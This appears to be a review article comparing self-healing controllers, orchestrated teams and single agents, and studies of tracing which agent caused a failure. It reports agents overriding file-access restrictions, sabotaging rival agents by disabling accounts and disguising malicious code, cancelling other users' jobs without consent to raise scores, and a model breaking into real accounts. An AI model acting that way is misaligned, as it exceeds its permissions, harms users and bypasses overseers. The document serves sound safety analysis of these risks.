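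In *When to Intervene?*, agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 naturally occurring errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. They finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, no better than the 20.6% they finished when they repaired none. These are correlations, and easy tasks may have errors that are easier to repair. Still, the results suggest giving an agent a few steps to recover before a controller intervenes. The study's predictor identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents would fail to repair, depending on the model, but the study didn't test whether intervening in those cases helped.

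### The self-healing orchestrator

Suresh Babu and Agrawal put the whole process in a controller outside the agent. Their loop resembles MAPE-K, with an explicit verification step:

1. A monitor records each action and its result.
2. A detector looks for signs of failure, such as a timeout or contradictory evidence.
3. A classifier infers the likely cause.
4. A policy chooses a repair that the remaining budget allows.
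5. A verifier accepts or rejects the repaired work. A rejection counts as a new sign of failure and sends the work through the loop again.

The fourth step chooses a repair using the policy $R_t = \pi(S_t, x_t, C_t, B_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the work, $x_t$ is the observed signal, $C_t$ is the inferred class of failure and $B_t$ is the remaining recovery budget. The signal and the class are separate inputs because one signal can have several causes.

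The budget has four parts:

$$B_t = (b_t^r, b_t^l, b_t^k, b_t^d)$$

The four counters track the remaining recovery attempts ($b_t^r$), time ($b_t^l$), cost ($b_t^k$) and recovery depth ($b_t^d$), which presumably limits how far one repair may lead to another. After each repair, successful or not, the controller subtracts what it used, so that $B_{t+1} = B_t - \Delta B(R_t)$. The version Suresh Babu and Agrawal built instead has six counters, for retries, replanning, tool substitutions, switches to another model, time and cost.

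Suppose a customer asks whether a shop has a kettle in stock. The inventory tool returns "12", but this figure comes from yesterday's stored copy and the shop has since sold out. $S_t$ contains the question, the plan and the figure. The detector detects yesterday's date and raises $x_t$, a warning about outdated content. The classifier sets $C_t$ to "stale context". $B_t$ still allows two attempts, so the policy refreshes the data. The new lookup bypasses the stored copy and returns 0. The verifier checks the reply "out of stock" against this figure and accepts it. If the new figure had also been outdated, the policy could have used the one remaining attempt to try another source and, if that failed, escalated.

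Blind retries would send the same request to the same stored copy and get 12 every time. If nothing checked the date, there would be no retry, and the customer would hear that the kettle was in stock.

### Results of the fault-injection test

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested the controller on 100 invented tasks, such as looking up a policy or calculating a shipping cost. They injected seven kinds of fault at six rates, from 0% to 50% per eligible step, and repeated each test with three random seeds. Testing five methods this way took 9,000 runs. A separate experiment gave three of the methods the same number of recovery attempts.

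| Method | Success, all runs | Success at the two highest fault rates | Success with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing orchestrator | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Fixed workflow, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | not tested |

Comparing methods with the same number of attempts is the most informative, because extra attempts can improve results on their own. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues had criticized self-correction studies that compared several model calls with one. The orchestrator's advantage was large with one attempt but almost disappeared with five, when the orchestrator reached 100.0%, retrying 99.2% and replanning 99.3%. Diagnosis therefore helps most when attempts are scarce or expensive.

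The results of removing parts of the orchestrator support this reading. Success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% without the classifier, and by the same amount when the controller no longer matched repairs to causes. Removing the traces had no effect on success but left no record of the repairs, so a team that judged its system only by completed tasks would have no reason to keep the traces.

When a run contained stale data, the orchestrator succeeded 100.0% of the time and blind retrying succeeded 73.1% of the time. Retrying probably did surprisingly well because the simulation drew new faults for each recovery attempt, so a repeated lookup could return current data by luck. In real systems, stored copies usually stay outdated until something refreshes them, so the test may have overstated how well retrying works.

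All these faults were detectable. In a further 7,200 runs, tools sometimes returned plausible wrong results without raising an error. The silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that are wrong with no error raised, was 0.0% for the orchestrator with its verifier and 17.6% without it. The other methods, none of which had a verifier, ranged from 13.2% to 15.5%. Measuring this rate requires knowing the right answers, which is easy in a benchmark and much harder in a live system.

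### Why the test favoured the orchestrator

The 0.0% figure is less impressive than it looks because the verifier was close to having an answer key. Suresh Babu and Agrawal defined a silent fault as a result that violated the task's success criterion, and their verifier used those same criteria. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had only the tool outputs to work from, and it let through most of the fabrications built on truncated data. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also didn't test retrying or replanning with the same verifier, so their result is evidence for verification more than for their particular orchestrator.

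The other conditions were favourable too. The tools were deterministic, and in the main test ordinary code stood in for the language model. Suresh Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the repairs, so the policy had a suitable response to every fault it met. They acknowledge this risk and call for independent benchmarks. They also describe the faults as matched across methods, but the random seed for each fault depended partly on the method, so the methods probably faced similar rates of faults, not identical faults. This would explain why the silent failure rate varied among methods that all lacked a verifier, but is unlikely to explain gaps of four points or more over 1,800 runs per method.

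A smaller test used a live model with local tools and injected faults. The orchestrator, retrying and replanning each completed all 30 runs, so the test couldn't rank them. In another comparison, the verifier raised the success rate from 96.7% to 100.0%, a difference of one run in 30.

For safety, the most important limitation is that a bad repair could only waste effort or give a wrong answer. The tools searched documents, looked up records and did calculations, but none could charge a customer, delete a file or change a password. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say that tools with irreversible effects need stronger verification, protection against repeated actions and possibly human confirmation. Their test had no human checkpoint, and a controller that sensibly stopped to ask for help would not have been credited with completing the task.

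The orchestrator chose every repair in the study, so the results support bounded, verified repair by a controller. They aren't evidence that agents should have the repair tools themselves, because no agent had them.

### When the agent holds the repair tool

In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions, which the harness normally prevented. This gave the agents a way to recover in tasks that depended on a file the operating system refused to open. Correct recovery rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V4, the strongest of the four agents in the baseline runs, and from zero to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest.

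This is one of the largest gains from self-correction in any of these experiments, and it came from an agent overriding an access restriction. That was harmless in the test, where the researchers had locked the file only to create a fault, but in a company somebody may have locked it to keep the agent out. The benchmark would score both cases as successful recovery, although the second is scope creep. The stronger agent also used the new power far more, so requiring permission for such repairs will probably matter more as models improve.

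## Controlled comparisons of central, peer and single-agent systems

A fair comparison between a single agent and an orchestrated team must give both the same model, tools and budget. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the largest experiment of this kind. They published it in December 2025 with 180 configurations, each testing one model in one arrangement on one benchmark, and have since expanded it to 260. Later studies used newer models, and two from Anthropic in 2026 examined what happens when agents interact as equals.

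### Five arrangements with equal budgets

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, peer ("decentralized"), central and hybrid teams. A lone self-correcting agent falls into the single-agent category. In the independent team, an aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. The peers debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. In the central team, a lead model cross-checked what its subagents returned. Subagents could message each other in the hybrid team but not in the central one.

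The researchers gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools. They equalised the budgets by capping the total number of iterations, so each member of a team got fewer than a single agent did.

The orchestrator was always a model, so the results don't apply to controllers written as code. The independent team was also tested only without a verifier, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between independent and central teams comes from having an orchestrator rather than from having any check.

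### Gains and losses by task

The six benchmarks gave very different results. The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Central, 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | Peer, 34.7% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | Peer, 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | Hybrid, 51.1% |
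| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | Independent, 35.0% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | 28.2% | Hybrid, 34.6% |

On financial analysis, the central team's success rate was 80.8% higher than the single agent's in relative terms. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third examines the effect on operations. The single agent had to do these tasks in turn and covered less.

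On the planning tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The central team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were unnecessary because the lookup was instantaneous and all the agents could already see the inventory.

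Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb from these results that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 94% of the model and benchmark pairs in the two benchmarks they added later. But there are exceptions in the table. Peers did better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a central orchestrator did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened when they accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark, since there are only six benchmarks.

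Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, with a 95% interval from 58.7% worse to 77.2% better. With an interval that wide, the average is not much use for choosing a design. For repair, the structure of the work is probably a more useful guide. Many repairs are sequential, because the agent has to find the cause before it can choose a fix, and apply the fix before it can test it. The planning results suggest that dividing such a job among several agents could make it go worse, although none of the benchmarks tested this directly.

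### What coordination costs

The single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4, peer teams 26.1, central teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth in turns $T$ with the number of agents $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These predictions are rough, because the formula was fitted to averages for each arrangement, and teams of the same size can differ a lot. With three agents, the independent team took 11.4 turns and the peer team took 26.1.

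Single agents also produced about three times as many successes per token as central teams, and five times as many as hybrid teams. This seems inconsistent with the statement that all systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, because single agents and central teams succeeded almost equally often and so should have been almost equally efficient. Perhaps the budget did not count the messages between agents.

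The strongest models in this experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published more recent figures in *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). It had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications, either alone or as a lead with up to five subagents at a time. Budgets were not equal, so the test shows what a customer would pay for a team. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents.

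Only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in quality. With GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, the team passed 84.9% of the tests and the single agent 77.6%. At maximum effort, the single agent passed 89.0%, but it cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team. With Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the team cost $122 per application, compared with $23.77 for the single agent, and took more than twice as long. Its 3.4-point gain could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each subagent keeps its own working notes and copy of the specification and resends both to the model with every call. A recovery budget set in money would therefore pay for fewer attempts by a team than by a single agent.

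Other comparisons found similar results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 and the same tools for all of them. At most one of the six beat the single agent. The other five trailed it by 2.56 to 11.29 points and cost more relative to what they achieved. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a study in which two coding agents working together did worse than one working alone.

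Developers who use a central team might reconsider where to put their best model. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, and teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. The test was about finding information, so the result may not apply to an orchestrator whose main job is to stop dangerous repairs.

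### The error amplification figures

The most quoted result from this experiment is about errors. In Google's summary of the earlier version, under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", Kim and colleagues wrote that independent teams "amplified errors by 17.2x" while central orchestration limited the amplification to 4.4 times. The figures for peer and hybrid teams are 7.8 and 5.1. On a quick reading, these figures suggest that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, and that an orchestrator prevents about three quarters of them.

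The figures can't mean that. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

The numbers are estimates from execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures. The Google summary defines it differently, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

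They also define a task-level measure, which is closer to what most readers have in mind. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed and $E$ is the share that fail. For the independent team, the published success rates give $(1 - 0.370)/(1 - 0.466)$, or about 1.18. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other arrangements.

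| Arrangement | Success rate | Amplification estimated from traces | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer team | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central team | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The independent team failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the central team failed about as often. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio of team to single-agent failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but only the independent team falls in that range on their own pooled rates. For single agents and central teams, the pooled rates equal the averages over the original four benchmarks, so they seem to leave out the two added later. Averaging all six benchmarks gives the central team a ratio of about 1.03, which doesn't change the conclusion.

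Pooling also hides differences between tasks, so a designer would learn more from the results for each task than from the pooled figure of 4.4. By the same formula, a central team had 0.57 times as many failures as a single agent in financial analysis and 1.66 times as many in planning.

The trace figures also predicted performance poorly. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations and found that error amplification had no significant effect after controlling for other factors (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence in either direction, because they used a single amplification value for each arrangement across every benchmark, which gave the model only five distinct values. They also found a link between amplification and worse results on tasks that single agents do well, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many effects at once.

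The full model explained about half of the variation in performance in the four-benchmark version (R² = 0.513), but only 37% with six benchmarks (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measurements added very little. The full model still identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, so it may be more useful for ranking designs than for predicting how well one will work.

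The same experiment provides better evidence that orchestrators catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues also counted specific kinds of error. Agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, but in only 8.3% under a central orchestrator. Contradictions also fell. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across the arrangements in which agents check each other, and rose by 4.6% in independent teams. These effects are moderate and believable. Coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in central teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. A central check seems to remove some mistakes but have enough other drawbacks that overall success hardly changes.

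### What happens when nobody is in charge

In each of these experiments, the agents shared a task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports several simulations in which Claude models had to work out their relations with each other.

Peers did well at work that needed little coordination. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They sent these findings to a separate arbiter agent, which decided whether each flaw was real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents searching separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two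 methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group also relied on central checking, since the arbiter verified every agent's findings.

Coordination was harder when agents had to build on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using five models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but merged few of them because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes merged.

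In some groups, one agent was designated chief executive and the other agents were told to take assignments from it. Neither this nor giving the agents fixed roles made much difference, and the games were bad in every version. This is little evidence about orchestrators in general, because the chief executive was just another agent with a title, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as having any special power to check or block work.

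Two experiments bear on whether a central agent can rely on what other agents tell it. In one, Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in communicating the facts and acting on them.

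In the other experiment, one agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A lead model depends on its subagents' reports in much the same way. Subagents probably give false reports by mistake far more often than on purpose, but a lead that accepts every report will be wrong either way.

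Using several copies of one model has its own risk, because they tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue each set up a program that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Each agent was only retrying to get its own job accepted. Limiting each agent's retries might not have prevented this, since the load came from all of them at once. A controller that could see the whole queue could at least have slowed them all down.

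The worst behaviour came from agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic placed three copies of the same model on separate machines and asked each to convert a shared program on a fourth machine into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, models of every generation came to treat the other agents' changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

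This is a form of scope creep that self-correction tools can produce. An agent that restores its missing program is, as far as it can tell, repairing a failure. If another agent is doing the same with a different program, each repair breaks the other agent's program, and both agents look for stronger methods. In this case the fault was in the instructions, so technical repairs could not have fixed it.

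The outcomes depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Most of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Some agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene, which was the right response. In several Mythos 5 episodes, though, the agents settled the conflict peacefully through a performance contest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions without involving the people whose decision it was.

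This experiment had no orchestrated version, so it doesn't show that a central controller would have prevented the conflict. A controller that assigned all the work would presumably have noticed three contradictory orders, but in practice the orders may come from three people who have never spoken to each other.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses 77 scenarios, built for the study, in which several users want things from one limited resource. It compares three setups. In the first, a single agent called the coordinator serves everyone. In the second, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. The third is the same as the second but without messaging. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the Sol and Terra versions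 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, though not every model ran in every environment.

The coordinator is a single agent that has access to everyone's preferences. It has no subagents, so the basic comparison is between one agent and a team of peers. The researchers tested a leader separately.

There were four environments:

- **A shared computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, and the budget can't cover them all. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the peer team 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.
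- **A queue for merging code.** Four users each want a change merged before a deadline, and there isn't time for all four. The coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5. The peer teams achieved 81% and 78%.
- **A fully booked clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments, so the agents have to move routine ones. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, and the peer teams 70.5% and 65.3%.
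- **Group orders and bookings.** One member of the group makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the peer team.

In one scenario in the budget environment, users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. One user needed results for an executive review on Monday, and another said Friday would be fine. Anyone who reads both requests can easily see a sensible plan, but with one agent per user, one agent has to propose it and the others have to accept it. Larger teams increasingly did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

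In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, often to different agents. When Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, so the failures weren't always due to missing information. The agents frequently booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messaging didn't necessarily help. Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could only read shared patient notes, and 69.5% when they could also message each other.

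A coded rule in the clinic's harness also caused some harm. It retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, and no other agent took over the retired agent's calls. With GPT-5.6 Terra in the version without messages, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back and reached a retired agent, and none of them got an appointment in time. Stopping a stalled agent is sensible, but the rule should also have redirected its calls.

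### When a leader helped and when a forced reading did

Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the teams that shared a computing budget. In some runs only the leader could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, leaders also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users.

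It isn't clear how much of this came from having a leader. The leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone." An agent with clearer priorities might score higher on a test that measures total value, whatever its role in the team.

The merge queue results support this reading. The team achieved 97% of the best possible value when a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader began by dropping the last change in the list. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well with no leader, as did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change. The team needed a decision about priorities, and a leader is one way to provide it.

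Clear instructions were enough in the clinic as well. The researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have these instructions.

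Having a leader made little difference for group orders. When the researchers reran failed team episodes without changing anything, 45.5% of the Opus 5 episodes and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 episodes succeeded, because the agents don't do the same thing every time. When only a leader could place the order, the figures were 47.4% and 29.4%.

A software check that blocked an agent from placing the order while it had unread messages rescued 73.1% of the Opus 5 episodes and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 ones. The check helped because even an agent with sole authority to order can do so before reading a relevant request. The request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of team episodes, but it had entered that agent's context by the time of the order in only 47% to 67%.

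The check is a small permission gate in the harness, so a developer could add it to a lone agent, a team of peers or a central system. It needs no orchestrator, and it works without interpreting the order or evaluating the agent's reasons. A similar gate for repairs might stop an agent from restarting a server until the agent had read any messages about that server.

### Better scores and worse conduct

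Agents in the budget environment could cancel anyone's jobs, because the tool recorded who cancelled a job but didn't check who owned it. Paliskara and colleagues found that the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, because cancelling a low-value job frees budget for a better one.

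Another study on Anthropic's alignment blog found a similar conflict in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A company that chose its arrangement by task success alone could therefore select for behaviour it would not knowingly allow.

Both Anthropic studies of peers recorded how agents behaved as well as whether they succeeded, which makes them more useful for assessing safety than a benchmark score. However, in *Worse Together*, Claude models judged whether agents had consent and whether they had made things up, and nobody compared those judgments with human ones. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur among the agents that companies run.

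None of these experiments measured damage to a live system. Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks, and the Anthropic simulations used invented patients, researchers and programs. Cancelling a job lowered a score by a few points or raised it. In a real company, it could destroy a colleague's only copy of a night's work, and the harm would depend on backups, who noticed and how soon they could repair it.

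## Studies of failure logs and the difficulty of finding the agent at fault

Researchers can measure auditability by giving a person or a model the complete record of a failed run, asking which agent caused the failure and at which step, and checking the answer against a label. This test is narrower than a real audit, which also covers who authorized an action and what else it affected. But an investigator who can't find the faulty step is unlikely to make much progress on those questions.

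### A taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 modes. Its taxonomy, MAST, groups these modes into three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises. System design issues include disobeying the task and lacking a stopping condition. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another said. Task verification failures are missing or incorrect checks of the results.

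According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), the taxonomy came from 150 traces and the expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

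A language model then labelled a larger set, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so guessing "absent" is usually right. The kappa, which corrects for this, is more informative and still fairly high, but the larger set has noisier labels than the 150 traces behind the taxonomy.

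MAST is a poor tool for deciding whether teams of agents fail more than lone agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues built it from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. A lone agent also has no other agent to ignore, so it will score well on misalignment between agents by definition.

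*Ask Your Advisor* has one finding that bears on controllers. The researchers used a benchmark of software bugs to compare ways of deciding when an agent should consult a stronger model. When something outside the agent made that decision, the agent often ignored the advice.

A failure mode that appears in a log also need not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. Incorrect verification (accepting a wrong result as right) was more common in failed runs, but it occurred in successful ones too. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

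### Naming the agent and the step

The Who&When benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can assign blame for a failed run. It contains 184 logs of such runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from teams assembled by a program, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with a central orchestrator. Human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the mistake step over several rounds of annotation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

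Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find it. The model could read the whole log at once, judge it one step at a time, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log held the error. For a set $D$ of failed runs, the two scores are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{agent}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a^*], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum \mathbb{1}[\hat{t} = t^*]$$

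where $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{t}$ are the agent and step that the method names, and $a^*$ and $t^*$ are the experts' labels. Naming the agent is easier. If a web-browsing agent acts at steps 3, 7 and 11 and makes its mistake at step 7, an answer of "step 11" still names the right agent.

Their best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. These scores are old, and so is the model behind the runs, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) identifies as GPT-4o. Researchers have since changed the test in several ways, so a higher score in a newer paper doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at the same task.

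*BLADE* (2026) makes the test harder and more realistic by withholding the correct answer to the original task, which someone investigating a live failure often won't have. *DeFA* (2026) reports exact matches but also gives more lenient scores, which accept answers up to one or three steps off. On a ten-step log with a three-step allowance, someone who always answered "step 5" would be marked right for seven of the ten possible positions.

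The largest change is in where the labels come from. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. Its makers injected an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the cases where the outcome changed to failure. This is better evidence of what caused a failure than an expert's reading of the log afterwards. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as Tsui found when models checked their own reasoning. The benchmark's files also contain metadata that reveals where the injected error is. *BLADE* strips this metadata out, and the score of any method that saw it would be meaningless.

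Many failures may not have a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 items for which experts can give several answers from different perspectives, and questions whether automatically labeled benchmarks are reliable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges given the same final response and correct answer still disagreed about the detailed cause of failure.

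Suppose a subagent returns last year's price, the orchestrator accepts it, and a second subagent puts it in a report. Under the earliest-error rule, the first subagent is at fault. A company that wants to prevent a repeat might prefer to blame the orchestrator, which was supposed to check the price. The rule probably makes orchestrators look better than they are, because an orchestrator's failure to catch a mistake always comes after the mistake.

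### What an orchestrator's messages show and hide

Central orchestration makes the logs easier to follow. The orchestrator tracks the whole task, so its messages summarise the goals, progress and changes of plan in one place. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugging tool built around these messages, which helps developers compare several runs of the same task, some of which may have failed.

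The tool first extracts the orchestrator's messages and sets aside the workers' logs as mostly noise. It then looks for points where consecutive messages differ sharply in meaning, which suggests that the system has moved on to a new subgoal. A language model summarises each stretch between these points as a milestone, such as "extracted the database schema", and the developer corrects the list. A diagram shows how each run moved between milestones and marks the transitions that failed, using a separate colour for those that later succeeded.

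In the case study, a developer examined five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished the whole task. The milestones showed that the runs had failed at different stages, and in one stage the developer found a web-browsing agent repeating the same searches without raising an error. Only that agent's raw log showed that the websites had blocked it with a CAPTCHA and that the orchestrator hadn't recognised the agent was stuck.

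The orchestrator's messages helped the developer find where to look, but they couldn't explain the failure because the orchestrator had not identified the cause. Any summary by a lead model has this problem, since a subagent's report may omit an action and the lead may then omit part of the report. The five developers Yan and colleagues interviewed when designing the tool consistently wanted access to the raw logs, which the tool keeps.

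There is little evidence that the tool works. Five other people each used it for about 70 minutes on one prepared case and liked it. One said that comparing logs by hand had taken hours. Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether the tool led people to the right cause more often than ordinary logs would. They also think automated diagnosis is still too limited to replace developers.

Central orchestration's advantage in tracing failures is probably larger over a team of peers than over a lone agent. Yan and colleagues suggest instructing each peer to report what it knows and intends in a standard format, but the record would then depend on the agents' own accounts. A lone agent already has everything in one transcript, though it can be very long.

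### Replaying a controller's decisions

An auditor can rerun a controller's decision to check why it was made if the controller is written as code and the system has stored the inputs. Bernstein, a Python scheduler for coding agents, assigns tasks without calling a model, so developers can reproduce scheduling bugs. Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* argues for this design. The scheduler also checks whether files exist and tests pass instead of relying on an agent's claim to have finished.

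This is the project's description of its own product, and it overstates some points. It lists manager failure as not applicable because there is no manager, but a coded scheduler can still have a faulty rule. Bernstein can also use a model once at the start to break a goal into tasks, and that decision is no more reproducible than any other model output. Its agents are also models, so a replay can show why the scheduler gave an agent a task, but not why the agent deleted a file while doing it.

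When the controller is a lead model, the log can preserve every instruction it gave, but an auditor can't rerun the model and expect the same instruction. The closest substitute is to rerun it many times and measure how often it makes the same choice. In September 2026, Anthropic used this method, called resampling, in an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Those models were all single agents, but the method would also work for a lead model.

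In one incident, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. A log of one run records only one of several possible outcomes, so an auditor who read only the original log could easily credit the model with good judgment when it had stopped by chance.

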